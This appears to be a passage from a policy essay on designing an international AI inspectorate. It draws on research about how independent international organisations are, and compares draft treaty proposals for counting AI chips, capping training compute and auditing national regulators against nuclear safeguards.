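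*Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), by the political scientist Ranjit Lall, compared the performance of more than 50 international organisations, using donor governments' evaluations and a survey of the organisations' own staff. Lall found that governments using organisations for narrow national purposes were a larger problem than international officials ignoring their instructions, which is the usual worry. Organisations performed better when their staff could set priorities and policies for themselves, but formal rules granting independence did not reliably give staff that freedom.

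Two other things protected organisations from government interference. Some worked closely with charities, businesses or other international bodies, which then had reasons to defend them. Others did work so technical that governments found it hard to supervise. Among agencies that deal with hunger, Lall found that the World Food Programme, which had many partners on the ground, had outperformed the more tightly controlled Food and Agriculture Organization.

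AI testing is technical, and a new body could share the work with universities, non-profit testers and national institutes. But Lall's sample is a poor match for such a body in other ways. Donors mainly evaluate organisations that deliver aid or development projects, which governments usually welcome, whereas an inspectorate may have to embarrass governments. The data also come from a single period, so some organisations may have gained their freedom by performing well.

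Randall Stone, another political scientist, is less optimistic about how far such freedom extends. *Controlling Institutions* (2011) argues that international organisations have both formal and informal rules. The formal rules give weaker states more influence than their power justifies, which persuades them to join. Under the informal rules, other members tolerate interference by the leading state when its vital interests are involved, which persuades that state to stay. Stone's main example is the International Monetary Fund, whose staff usually set the terms of loans without much interference. But when a country important to the United States was in serious trouble, Washington intervened and the fund demanded fewer reforms.

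If Stone is right, an AI body could build a good record on routine tests and still give way in an important case, such as a dangerous flaw found in a leading American model a week before its launch. Lall's evidence comes mostly from ordinary work and provides little information about such cases. The body could make interference more visible by publishing its test plan and promising to release its results by a fixed date. Officials would then have to explain a missing result, although they might accept some embarrassment to protect a company they considered vital.

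### What AI inspectors would check

Many proposals for an AI inspectorate would give it work that the national institutes have never done. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit. The non-profit believes that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction and that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. Its draft treaty would stop the development of such AI, possibly for decades.

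A "coalition technical body" would check compliance. Members would have 120 days to move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s into declared data centres. They would give the body a register of the chips' locations and serial numbers and update it at least every 90 days. They would need the body's approval to move chips, and an inspector would have to confirm that broken ones had been destroyed.

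The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the individual calculations a chip performs), a limit that some models already exceeded in 2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to show the body its code and data beforehand and use only approved methods. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to give written permission. If the new model seemed dangerous, the body could order a pause.

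The limit of 16 chips comes from the time an unmonitored cluster would need to complete a given amount of training:

time = total operations / (number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of time in use)

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. Sixteen of them running at half their maximum rate would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. A cheater with that many chips could therefore train a small model in secret, but training a banned one would be very slow.

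This safety margin depends on training methods staying the same. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, to prevent someone from training the same model, inspectors would have to watch clusters of about five chips after one year and fewer than two after two years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and would enforce this through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Such enforcement would be far more intrusive than anything AISI does, and probably harder than counting chips.

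The body's independence would be limited. The United States and China would initially make up its Executive Council, and either could veto the body's decisions. The council would also have to approve challenge inspections by consensus, so each country could apparently block an inspection of its own facilities. The OPCW's members deliberately gave an accused country no such veto. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely on their own intelligence as well, and acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

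*Keep the Future Human* (2023), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, also proposes an agency like the IAEA. Owners of large computing facilities would report their AI computation to it, and later the hardware would send the figures directly. The agency would agree on computation limits with member states and could lower them as methods improved. Developers could still train and run systems below the limits, though some systems would be subject to international standards.

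Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues propose a much less restrictive plan in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international AI organisation would certify countries rather than companies or models. Its auditors would check whether a country's regulator enforced agreed standards, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities rather than airlines. Members could refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. The organisation could certify countries without a copy of anyone's model, but it would have to tell a major power when that country's regulator was failing.

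These plans involve several different tasks, and the institutes have experience of few of them.

| Task | What inspectors would do | Closest existing experience |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Compare serial numbers with sales records and visit data centres | IAEA accounting |
| Finding hidden data centres | Follow up power use, satellite images and tips | IAEA and OPCW investigations |
| Checking what chips are doing | Distinguish training from running an existing model | Early experiments |
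| Approving a training run | Read code and data before training starts | Very little |
| Testing the finished model | Try to bring out its dangerous abilities | AISI and CAISI |
| Auditing regulators | Examine laws, staff and enforcement | International aviation audits |

An AISI tester usually examines a model that a developer has agreed to provide, to find out what it can do. An inspector looking for a secret data centre would have to find out whether a model exists at all, while dealing with a government that might be lying. Skill at testing models is therefore weak evidence of skill at finding them. AISI's expertise would help in testing any model that inspectors obtained and in deciding which abilities should trigger a pause, but inspectors could not use it to check whether the register of chips was complete.

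### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Nuclear accounting works because a kilogram of uranium can be in only one place, so a theft reduces the closing stock. Someone who steals a model by copying it leaves the original in place, so the same calculation would show nothing missing. The thief can also make many more copies. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would count chips, which, like uranium, can be in only one place at a time.

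Controlling chips does not recall models that are already public. The IAEA never had this problem, because enriched uranium cannot be downloaded. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above their proposed limit, many of which anyone could download. Their draft would let people continue using these models but ban large amounts of further training.

AI also changes much faster than nuclear technology. Uranium for a bomb needs roughly the same enrichment today as in 1945, so a limit written into a nuclear treaty can last for decades. An AI limit might need changing every year. The draft would let the technical body's head tighten the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. For comparison, 27 years after the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, a quarter of the states with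 comprehensive safeguards still had no such protocol in force.

Private companies own most of the advanced AI chips and rent many of them to customers. Inspectors who examined a training run might see medical records, bank data or a rival's trade secrets. The difference from nuclear inspection is one of degree, since private companies also own nuclear power stations in some countries, but a nuclear plant makes one main product and does not run programs for thousands of customers. Scher and colleagues would keep the data centres privately owned and give inspectors supervised access to the data, with a log of who had seen what.

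Some parts of the job may be easier than nuclear inspection. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and power demand. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

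Declaring data centres could also make them targets. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that large declared facilities are easier to disable if a country breaks the agreement. A government that had watched the attacks on Iran's declared nuclear sites might see this as a reason not to sign. Inspectors could offer some reassurance by keeping the register secret, but the countries most able to attack a data centre would probably know where it was anyway.

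Governments can test some of these checks before there is a treaty. The Lowy Institute proposes trials in Australia, which has 160 data centres and an office that already handles nuclear and chemical inspections. Australia's AI institute has no role in verification and no connection to that office. The trials could start with power monitoring, since early research suggests that patterns of electricity use can help to distinguish AI training from other computing. One team could run a mixture of permitted and forbidden jobs in a working data centre while another tried to identify them from the meter readings. The error rate would help the designers of an inspectorate more than most of what the institutes have published about models.
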